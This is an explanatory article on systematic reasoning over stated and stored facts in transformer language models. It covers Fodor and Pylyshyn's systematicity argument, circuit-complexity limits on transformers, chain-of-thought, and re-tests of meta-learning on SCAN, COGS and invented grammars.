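# Systematic Reasoning over Symbolic Facts in Neural Language Models, and Why It Is Hard to Control

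## What it means to reason systematically over facts

Systematic reasoning over symbolic facts means drawing the conclusions that follow from a set of facts and rules, regardless of the names, wording or subject matter involved. Conventional logic software is designed to do this by matching the form of a rule against the form of a fact and recording the result. A neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units whose connections get their strengths from training on examples, has no such procedure built in. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether networks can acquire the ability. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) studied this question in pre-trained language models, which are networks that learn to predict text from a very large corpus before any training for a particular task. They judged that the models of that time could reason to some extent,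 but not systematically, and that the ability was hard to control.

In one example, a user asks a model whether a whale has a belly button, and the model answers no. The user then types in "A mammal has a belly button" and asks again. That sentence doesn't mention whales, so to reach the right answer from it, the model has to supply the fact that a whale is a mammal.

The sentence the user typed is a stated fact, meaning a fact or rule in the model's input. Papers often call this explicit knowledge. "A whale is a mammal" is a stored fact, or implicit knowledge, which the model learned in training and holds in its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Talmor and colleagues also separate facts in the narrow sense, which describe one particular thing (John Lennon is a member of The Beatles), from rules, which describe a whole class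 (mammals have belly buttons). A hop is a step of inference that uses one fact or rule. The whale question takes two hops, from whale to mammal and from mammal to belly button, and the user can see only the rule used in the second.

An inference is valid when its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false. That depends on the form of the argument, which here is: every A is a B, every B has P, so every A has P. Replace "belly button" with "feathers" and the conclusion is that whales have feathers. The conclusion is false, but the inference is as valid as before, because the fault lies in the premise that mammals have feathers. Invented words would make no difference either. (In everyday English "a mammal has a belly button" tolerates exceptions. The pattern reads it as holding for every kind of mammal.)

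### How a model comes to store facts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other lists into each list, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. The network uses the final lists to compute a probability for each token that might fill a given position.

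Pre-training sets the network's parameters, which start out random. The training program gives the network text with a token missing. In most current models this is the next token; in RoBERTa, the model that Talmor and colleagues used, it is a word blanked out somewhere in the passage. The program compares the network's probabilities with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of words. A network whose parameters reflect the fact that whales are mammals predicts text about whales a little better, so training tends to push the parameters that way without anyone entering the fact.

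Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on examples of a chosen task. Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge statements. They gave it a list of facts followed by a hypothesis, such as that a whale has a belly button, and had it output a probability *p* that the hypothesis was true. The penalty for each example was −log *p* if the hypothesis was true and −log(1 − *p*) if it was false, so the penalty was largest for confident wrong answers. Training changed the parameters to reduce the penalty.

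A database would store "whale: mammal" as an entry that a person could look up or delete. A transformer has no such entry, and the same parameters help predict text about whales, tax law and football. The patterns of activity in a running network are no easier to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes distributed representations as patterns across all of a network's units, in which no single unit codes for a symbol and similarities between patterns encode the relations between meanings. As a result, people can't list what a model has stored and have to query it instead. They also can't change the stored facts by typing a correction into the input. The user's sentence about mammals works only while it stays in the input, so Talmor and colleagues made lasting correction depend on a system that retrieves the sentence in later conversations.

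### What to make of a missing fact

A tester also has to decide how to treat unstated facts before marking an answer right or wrong. The closed-world assumption treats anything that cannot be derived from the stated facts and rules as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *ProofWriter* (2020), a study of models that generate proofs over English sentences, uses both assumptions and allows "Unknown" as an answer only under the open-world assumption.

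*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) includes an example whose answer depends on whether we assume a closed or an open world. A record states that a piece of software, Service F, passed its unit tests. A rule allows a service to go into production if it has passed its tests and has deployment approval, but the record has no information about approval. In a closed world, Service F may not go into production, because an approval that is not on record is assumed not to exist. In an open world, whether it may go into production is unknown, because the approval may exist somewhere else.

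Under a strict closed-world assumption, with the user's one sentence as the only input, the correct answer to the whale question is that a whale has no belly button, because no stated fact makes it a mammal. The assumption suits tests that supply all the necessary facts and rules, such as those in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), which trained transformers on facts and rules written as English sentences. A test of stored knowledge cannot use the assumption in this form.

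Models do not always follow the convention that a prompt sets for missing facts. Belardinelli and colleagues posed 320 scenarios in three versions each: open world, closed world, and a local closed world, where absence means "false" only for the kinds of fact that the prompt declares complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, but in the 192 scenarios where the convention can change the answer, it got all three versions right only 77.4% of the time. In most of its errors, it answered "unknown" even though the prompt had declared the relevant records complete. Llama 4 Maverick scored 99.3% on the same scenarios, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain the other models' errors.

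Rules containing "not" require a further choice of convention. For example, suppose e holds if f does not, and f holds if e does not. Either can be true without the other, and the rules don't determine which. One convention in logic accepts e because it is true in some consistent reading, another rejects e because it is not true in every consistent reading, and a three-valued convention leaves e undefined. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated problems containing such loops, along with loop-free controls, and told the model which convention to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 such prompts in the main test correctly. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention. The strongest current models can therefore follow a well-specified convention, at least on problems of the one size in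 that test.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The word "systematic" entered this field from a dispute about the human mind. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* against connectionism, which tries to explain thought by networks of simple units instead of by operations on structured symbols. They called the symbolic view "Classical". They wrote that both sides accept that the mind has states that represent the world, but disagree about whether those states are built out of parts.

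The argument starts from language. A traveller can memorise from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This link between abilities is called systematicity. It applies to grammar but not to vocabulary, which people do learn item by item, as from a phrase book.

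If "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same parts, combined by the same rules, and each word contributes about the same meaning to both, then anyone who can understand one sentence can understand the other. This connection would be unexplained if each sentence were a single unit with no parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this reasoning to thoughts. They argue that because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the mental representations behind the two thoughts must also have the same parts.

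Fodor and Pylyshyn treat inference in the same way, and this part of their argument bears most directly on reasoning over facts. P follows from "P and Q and R", and it also follows from "P and Q". On the Classical view, a mind makes both inferences by one operation, which detaches a part from a conjunction. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in view, each whole proposition has its own node. The label "P and Q" on a node is there only for the reader, and a link from that node to the node for P doesn't guarantee any other link. A designer could therefore build a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Human minds do not have gaps like this, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind's architecture is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

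They left connectionists one possible reply, which is that a network might implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents this as a dilemma. Either a network has structured representations, in which case it implements the Classical architecture rather than competing with it, or it lacks them and leaves systematicity unexplained.

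Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. They granted that one could choose to build only networks that can represent *bRa* whenever they can represent *aRb* (*a* and *b* being two things and *R* a relation such as loving), but they asked what mechanism would enforce that policy. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make the point with a language of exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A plain list of the four produces flawless behaviour and is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language, but it doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences rather than just three.

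Several replies dispute the claim that symbols do any better. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts one from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. A symbolic machine can have "John", "Mary" and "loves" in its alphabet and a program that writes "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", so it builds sentences from parts without being systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that such machines are possible, but point out that a symbol system is systematic unless someone adds a special restriction. David Chalmers objected that the 1988 argument would rule out systematic thought in any neural network, including the brain.

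Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, agreed that making a network systematic takes ingenuity, and he proposed a way to do it. His scheme multiplies a vector for each role by a vector for whatever fills it and adds up the results, so that "John loves the girl" becomes roughly lover ⊗ John + loved ⊗ girl. Swapping the fillers gives "the girl loves John". The parts can be recovered even though the network contains no string of symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites evidence that people themselves use heuristics that depart from the symbolic ideal, and suggests that trained networks may describe people better than purely symbolic models do.

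Aizawa's reply seems the most damaging, because it removes the idea that symbols alone guarantee anything, but it does little to help the case for networks. A transformer is not a collection of one-node propositions, so the 1988 picture of arbitrary gaps does not describe it. Its general design does not rule out such gaps either, so each model has to be tested for them.

### Generalisation

Machine learning researchers mostly test for generalisation, meaning success on cases that differ from the training examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas observe that generalisation concerns behaviour. A system could pass every such test, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about explanation would still be unanswered. Goodale and Mascarenhas raise this as one of their objections to the claim that a training method called meta-learning has met Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge.

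Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, similarly distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations, and find that benchmarks mostly test behaviour. They use Robert Hadley's (1994) three grades of systematic behaviour. A weakly systematic system handles familiar words in new combinations, provided that each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A quasi-systematic system can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can handle a word in a position it never occupied in training, such as "Mary" as the subject of a verb when training only included it as an object.

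Inferring the mechanism from behaviour is risky, whether the subject passes or fails a test. Psychologists gave animals a matching task meant to require a grasp of "same" and "different", but later work showed that some animals had solved it by responding to how much variety a set of items contained. A child may also fail a test because of distraction, despite having the ability it measures. The mechanism hardly matters to a user who needs one right answer, but it does matter for predicting how a model will do on problems that nobody has tried. For that, Vegner and colleagues recommend looking inside the network as well as studying its behaviour.

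### Three demands on controllable reasoning

Reasoning is controllable when it uses the facts and rules in the input, changes when those facts or rules change, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. These are three separate requirements for the whale model.

A model that reasons systematically has to follow the given premises. If a user writes "Suppose that mammals have no belly buttons", the model should conclude, within that supposition, that a whale has none. A model that relies on its stored facts instead of the premise fails here, even if those facts are true.

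A model that reasons systematically should apply a correction to everything that follows from it. If a user tells the model that mammals have belly buttons, it should conclude that dolphins, bats and camels have them too, and draw any further conclusions that follow. A model that then answers correctly about whales but not about dolphins has corrected one answer without applying the rule. Clark and colleagues had already listed correctability as a possible benefit of systems that reason over plain sentences, and Talmor and colleagues hoped that a single sentence would fix future mistakes as well as the present one.

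Finally, a systematic reasoner must give the same answer when the sentences are reordered or paraphrased, when names are changed consistently, or when an irrelevant remark is added.

A test of any one of these alone can easily mislead. A model that answers yes to everything is perfectly stable under rewording. In *ClosureBench*, a fixed policy for missing facts can score 70% overall without getting any of the 192 convention-dependent scenarios right in all three versions. Models can also be unstable on problems whose logic has not changed. When Bao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules, each of the three open-weight models was sensitive to the order in more than half of the cases.

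## What theory says a transformer can compute

Some limits apply to every transformer of a given design, whatever text it was trained on. Computer scientists derive these limits by treating the transformer as a kind of computer and working out which problems it could solve with at least one setting of its parameters.

Theoretical arguments about what a transformer can compute start from its fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the lists of numbers for all tokens at the same time, using only what the previous layer produced, so a step of inference that needs the result of another step has to wait for a later layer. A model with 32 layers therefore has 32 rounds in which information can move between tokens before it produces the next token, regardless of the prompt's length. An ordinary program, by contrast, can repeat a loop as many times as a problem requires. The parallel design makes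 training on huge amounts of text practical, but *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) suggested that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

### The TC⁰ bound

Merrill and Sabharwal made the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free arrangement of gates that takes in 0s and 1s. In a threshold circuit, each gate outputs 1 if the number of 1s among its inputs is at least, or at most, some set number. Such a gate can compute AND by requiring every input to be 1, or OR by requiring at least one.

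TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input length *n* grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Merrill and Sabharwal used the "uniform" version of the class, in which a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length.

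Log-precision transformers can provably compute only functions in TC⁰. Log precision means that each number has on the order of log *n* bits, enough to record a position in the input but not to hold the whole input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) showed that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width and precision grow as a power of *n*. The bound still holds because constant-depth circuits can compute the weighted averages in each attention layer, and extra width only adds room for storing intermediate values. If the precision stays constant, the transformer falls into AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates and cannot count.

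These results need no unproved assumptions, but arguments that a particular useful problem lies outside TC⁰ rely on conjectures. Rules such as "every whale is a mammal" can be drawn as arrows from one category to another. Deciding whether whales are animals then means checking whether a path of arrows leads from "whale" to "animal". Rules with several conditions ("if A and B, then C") are Horn clauses, and they make the problem harder.

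| Problem | Example | Outside TC⁰ if |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a state through many changes | Where five cups end up after a list of shuffles | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Finding a path of arrows | Chaining rules with one condition each | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Horn satisfiability | Chaining rules with several conditions | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| General satisfiability | Puzzles with any mix of "and", "or" and "not" | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

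P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of *n*, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check that fast. NL contains the problems that a computer can solve with only about log *n* bits of memory if it may guess, where it succeeds if any sequence of guesses works. NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with log *n*. Each conjecture in the table follows from the one above it, so the lower ones are safer to assume.

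Experts expect all four conjectures in the table to be true, though a widely trusted conjecture in this field has just failed. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. None of the limits on transformers discussed here depends on that hypothesis. Aaronson also reports proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP itself remained unproved on 24 November 2026. ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026) includes a recent preprint in which William Hoza proves that NL equals UL, the class in which at most one run of guesses succeeds. This proof leaves all four conjectures open.

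### Combining two facts in a single layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit that does not rely on an unproven conjecture and applies at realistic sizes. In one example, the prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771, then asks for the birthday of Frédéric's father. The model has to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps a person to his father and *f* maps a person to his birthday. In the general problem, the prompt lists *n* values of each function.

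An attention layer contains several heads, which are attention operations that run side by side. Let *H* be the number of heads, *d* the number of values that each head outputs and *p* the number of bits per value. The theorem is that a single layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*.

A layer with 32 heads, each of which outputs 128 values of 16 bits, has *H*(*d* + 1)*p* = 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048. With 1,000 people in the prompt, *n* log₂ *n* is only about 10,000, so the theorem does not rule anything out. The two quantities are equal at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, *n* log₂ *n* is about 132,900, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate, which is the difference between the two quantities divided by 3*n* log₂ *n*. This is about 17% of questions, averaged over randomly chosen functions.

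The proof counts the bits about *f* that reach the layer's output. Each head outputs a weighted average over the whole input, and the sentences that state *f* contribute to that average only through *d* sums and one total weight, or *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits across all heads. The weights can depend on the name in the question, but not on who that person's father is, because no earlier layer has computed that. The same bits must therefore work for any entry of *f* that the question might need. There are *nⁿ* possible versions of *f*, so if there are fewer than *n* log₂ *n* bits, two different versions must produce the same bits. The layer then gives the same answer for both versions, even on a question where their correct answers differ.

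This argument fails with a second layer, since the first can find the father and the second can attend to his birthday. Peng and colleagues state that their result does not hold for multiple layers. They also point out that *g* plays almost no part in the proof. The proof relies on how little information one layer can bring to one position, so the same reasoning covers a plain lookup, such as a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the question's last token.

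*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the limit to any fixed number of layers *L*, again without relying on an unproven conjecture. Its task chains *L* functions, and every step also needs a piece of the question, which comes at the end of the prompt. In the decoder-only transformers behind today's leading language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network therefore cannot use the question while processing the functions, so it cannot combine the steps in advance. *L* layers can do the task only if the model's size grows with a power of *n*, while *L* + 1 layers can do it with a far smaller model.

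Their bound applies at much less realistic sizes, because it requires *Hdp* to be at most *n* raised to the power 2^(−4*L*). For one layer, that is the sixteenth root of *n*. The example layer above has *Hdp* = 65,536, or 2¹⁶, so the bound applies to it only for prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷.

### What more layers make possible

A transformer can often follow a chain of *k* hops in far fewer than *k* layers, because it can work on all parts of the chain at once. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother. After some preparation, the position for each person holds the name of that person's mother. In the next layer, each position attends to the mother's position and copies the name there, which is the grandmother's. One more layer of the same copying reaches four generations back, and the next reaches eight.

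In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a result of this kind for a task on strings of letters. One hop takes the last letter of the string, finds its previous occurrence and moves to the letter that followed it. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to a "b", and a second hop from that "b" leads to "c". A transformer with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers and one head per layer can do *k* hops, so 16 hops take six layers and 1,000 hops take eleven. They also showed that a transformer of modest width cannot do the task with far fewer layers if a conjecture about parallel computing holds. The conjecture is that a group of machines with limited memory needs on the order of log *N* rounds of messages to tell one ring of *N* points from two rings of *N*/2.

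The TC⁰ bound assumes a fixed number of layers, so it also doesn't apply to transformers that add layers as the input grows. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a looped transformer, which repeats a block of layers, can track states and find paths through a graph with about log₂ *n* repetitions. It finds paths by the same doubling method. A path of length at most 2ℓ runs from *i* to *j* exactly when, for some node *k*, paths of length at most ℓ run from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*.

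The construction uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers for a graph with *n* points, so an ordinary 32-layer transformer could handle up to 128 points and an 80-layer one up to about 2.1 billion. It also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the 80-layer limit practically unbounded, but this takes only the layers into account.

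Peng and colleagues' argument does not apply to a transformer with an extra layer, and that layer also makes it possible to search a graph with much smaller layers. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a single layer that carries out depth-first search, which follows one route to a dead end before backing up, needs a size (heads × width × precision) that grows as *N*² on dense graphs with *N* points. With two layers, each needs a size of only about *N* log *N*. Each further layer multiplies how far ahead the search can reach.

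Chaining rules with several conditions is harder, and is among the hardest problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers with about log *n* layers cannot solve these problems unless very shallow circuits can solve every problem in P, which few experts believe.

### How written steps extend the limit

Writing a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps before the answer, is another way around a model's fixed number of layers. Each token the model writes is added to its input, and all the layers then run again. If a model writes "Turing was born in London", its next pass can start from London. A one-layer model that writes *L* steps can solve the task that Chen and colleagues proved hard for an *L*-layer model that writes none. This result was the first to prove an advantage for written steps without relying on a conjecture.

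How much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that transformers writing only about log *n* steps remain in TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier result that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps may grow as a power of *n*. Those problems include chaining Horn clauses of any number and length. Present-day reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so the TC⁰ bound applies to each pass of the model but not to its reasoning as a whole.

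However, writing out steps is slower than using more layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least *k* tokens to make *k* hops, unless it is very large. For 1,000 hops, it would have to write at least 1,000 tokens, whereas a transformer with eleven layers could make the same hops in one pass. They left open whether deeper models that write steps can use fewer tokens. Long chains of steps also give errors more chances to build up.

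### What training finds

All the positive results so far show that some setting of the parameters solves the problem. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that standard training is not guaranteed to find such a setting.

Two experiments with trained transformers fit the theory. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on their letter task with up to 16 hops. Six layers were enough for 16 hops, five for 8 and four for 4, as the formula predicts, and the attention patterns resembled the method in the proof. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track shuffles of five objects. They measured the longest sequence each model could track with at least 95% accuracy, using the best of several training runs. With the width fixed, doubling that length required about 4.8 more layers. By their fitted line, 6 layers could track about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310. Doubling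 the width of a 6-layer model added only about 7 shuffles.

Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues describe a "globality barrier". They measure a task by the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with the overall counts of each token, give useful information about the answer. They argue that if this number grows with the size of the problem, ordinary transformers cannot learn the task efficiently from examples. They support this with experiments and with proofs that need extra assumptions.

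A transformer with about log *n* layers can tell whether a shuffled list of links between points forms one ring or two, since it can find which points are connected. But this is hard to learn. Any small group of links looks the same in both cases, so the model must follow most of a ring to tell whether it closes early. Training improves a network through small adjustments, and partial progress on this task brings almost no improvement in its predictions. In the experiments of Abbe and colleagues, giving the model blank space for intermediate work did not remove this barrier, but training it on well-chosen intermediate steps did.

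This may also explain why the other two experiments went so well. Sanford and colleagues mixed problems of every length from 0 to 16 hops, and Merrill and Sabharwal gave the correct arrangement after every shuffle, so the networks in both experiments could learn from answers to easier versions of the problem. Training a model only on the final answers to long deductions doesn't provide those easier answers.

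### What the proofs imply for a trained model

An impossibility proof covers every setting of the parameters, so no amount of training data can overcome it. But most of these proofs concern perfect accuracy on inputs beyond some unstated length, and a model may still do well on every input it receives in practice. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how wide the gap between theory and practice can be. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The 2026 overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* calls relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

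The theorems also leave out much of what makes reasoning systematic. They predict trouble when a chain gets longer, a prompt lists more facts or a rule has more conditions. They don't explain why a model would apply the rule about mammals to whales but not to dolphins, since both questions take the same two hops, or why it would fail when the names change. If a model makes such errors on short problems, the cause must be what it learned.

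## Small networks trained on artificial languages

Researchers can most easily check what a network has learned when they control everything it has seen. This is hardly possible with a pre-trained language model, whose corpus contains billions of words, so many experiments train a network from scratch on an invented language. The researchers train it on some of the combinations that the language allows and test it on others that they held back. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations correctly when each part appeared in training. A second test, on items from the same mixture as the training examples, checks whether the network learned the task at all.

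### SCAN and COGS

One widely used language of this kind is SCAN, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2018). The network has to translate commands into sequences of actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the "jump" test, the training commands combine the other verbs in many ways but show "jump" only by itself, with the answer JUMP. The network is then tested on commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In the length test, the correct answers are longer than any in training. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They handled commands that differed only a little from the training commands, but failed when a command required systematic composition.

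COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, uses simple English sentences. The network receives a sentence such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma" and has to output a logical formula that records what was drawn and who drew it. The benchmark has 21 types of new combination. Eighteen test new words or familiar words in new places, and the other three use new and more complex sentence structures. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. Hadley's strongest grade of systematicity requires handling such a word correctly.

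Five years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer on both benchmarks in two ways in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained at least one mistake.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, same mixture as training | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
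| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, same mixture as training | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| COGS, the 18 word-level types | 6.08% | 0.87% |

With ordinary training, the transformer learned SCAN perfectly but got almost every new "jump" command wrong. It made errors far less often on COGS, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the benchmark.

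The second column comes from a change in the training data. For most training examples, a program shuffled the meanings of the basic words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one example and LOOK in the next. The input also contained ten translated commands that the network could use to work out the current meanings. Words such as "twice" and "around" kept their meanings throughout. For the test, the researchers restored the normal meanings and always included "jump", translated as JUMP, among the ten commands.

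The two columns therefore measure somewhat different abilities. After ordinary training, the network has to use the meaning of "jump" stored in its parameters, whereas after meta-learning it can read that meaning in its input, as a stated fact. The comparison shows that the transformer design doesn't prevent a network from using a new word in new combinations, but it doesn't show that a network can do this with words whose meanings it has stored.

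The shuffling did not help with new structures either. The meta-learning network got every item wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three structural types in COGS.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni call their method meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning problems in the hope that it gets better at learning. Their main experiment uses a language of invented words that translate into coloured discs. Some words name a colour, and others are functions that rearrange or repeat the discs that neighbouring words produce.

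Suppose "dax" stands for a red disc, "wif" for green, "lug" for blue and "zup" for yellow. "Fep" triples the disc before it, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. In the study examples, "zup" appears only by itself, much as "jump" does in SCAN's training set.

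In this language "kiki" applies last, so the query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" splits at that word. The left part, "dax blicket zup", gives red, yellow, red. The right part, "zup fep", gives three yellow discs. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red.

The network never receives these rules. Training works as follows:

1. A program invents a grammar at random, with four colour words and three function words.
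2. It uses the grammar to generate 14 study examples and 10 queries.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as one long string, and outputs a sequence of discs.
4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the target answer more probable. It also uses the study examples themselves as queries, so the network practises looking up an answer as well as working one out.
5. The next problem, or episode, has a new grammar, in which a word that meant "red" may now mean "repeat three times".

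Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 such episodes. For the final test, they froze its parameters and used a grammar that was not in the training set, so the network could learn about that grammar only from the examples in its input.

The researchers gave the same test to 25 people recruited online. The participants produced exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the study examples. When the network's answers were sampled at random according to its probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers. In the most systematic of ten training runs, the network's most probable answer was always correct. A transformer trained in the ordinary way on just the 14 study examples got no query right in any of ten runs. GPT-4, then among the strongest language models, reached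 58% on the task.

The close match with people is partly a product of the training. Lake and Baroni paired 20% of the training queries with the kinds of wrong answers people give, such as one disc for every word, and chose that share to fit the measured human accuracy. This served their aim of modelling human behaviour, but it makes the similar accuracy, 82.4% for the network and 80.7% for people, weak evidence that the two work alike. The mix of errors also differed, with one disc per word accounting for 56.3% of the network's errors and 24.4% of people's. People also managed the task after about 23 minutes in the experiment, without 100,000 practice languages.

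*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* also supports the basic effect. After meta-learning, a network did well on combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples.

### Re-tests of the trained network

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, based on new tests and on their interpretation of the original argument. They tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without deliberate errors, because it was the most accurate.

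They first tested the network within the original test grammar, keeping the study examples but replacing the longest query with 100 randomly generated ones. They ran each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under all assignments, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

They closely examined queries of the same form as the one worked through above, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The network answered correctly in 1,993 of 4,320 cases, or 46%. Another 1,045 answers fit a grouping of the words that the grammar does not intend, and the other 1,282 fit no possible grouping. Lake and Baroni's own test had used a similar query, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network handled well. But the answer to that query is six yellow discs even if the network swaps the halves wrongly or groups the words wrongly, so success on it was much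 less informative than it looked.

Accuracy also depended on which colour the network had seen only in isolation, although colours are interchangeable in these languages. On the same form of query, the network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Brenden Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised overall accuracy to 64%, and accuracy with yellow to 41%. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider this improvement a further weakness, since the order of the examples shouldn't matter either. Controllable reasoning requires answers to stay the same when only names and order change, and the network's answers don't.

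Every function in the training grammars produced between two and eight discs. In the last set of tests, Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers and found that accuracy fell as the number rose towards eight. The network couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving the disc alone. With rules outside the range of two to eight, it even failed to copy answers printed in its input. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle rules of that length, although it had been trained on shorter and longer ones.

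Lake and Baroni had partly conceded this last point in 2023. They wrote that MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone won't make a standard network generalize beyond them. They also reported that their best network could infer some rules not used in training, though the later tests suggest that this success was narrow. The failures within the original grammar are harder to explain, because there the network had all the practice that the method prescribes. Goodale and Mascarenhas's critique lacks a human comparison, since they did not give their new queries to people. They expect that people would do better, which is very plausible for the repetition rules, but people got about a fifth of the original queries wrong.

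Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also questioned how new the test problems were. Lake and Baroni had tested their trained networks on 200 grammars that did not match any training grammar. Woydt and colleagues compared only the function rules, ignoring the choice of words and colours, and found that 179 of the 200 grammars used a set of rules that had already occurred in training. A network could therefore have memorised common sets of rules and used the study examples only to find out which word went with which rule. That skill would still be useful, but more limited than working out an unfamiliar grammar.

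Woydt and colleagues also ran one of the trained networks ten times on every query. Its success rates on the three worst grammars were 41%, 52% and 54%. On the worst, it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "three times". The network appears to be the version whose training included human-like errors, so it may have been trained to make some of these mistakes.

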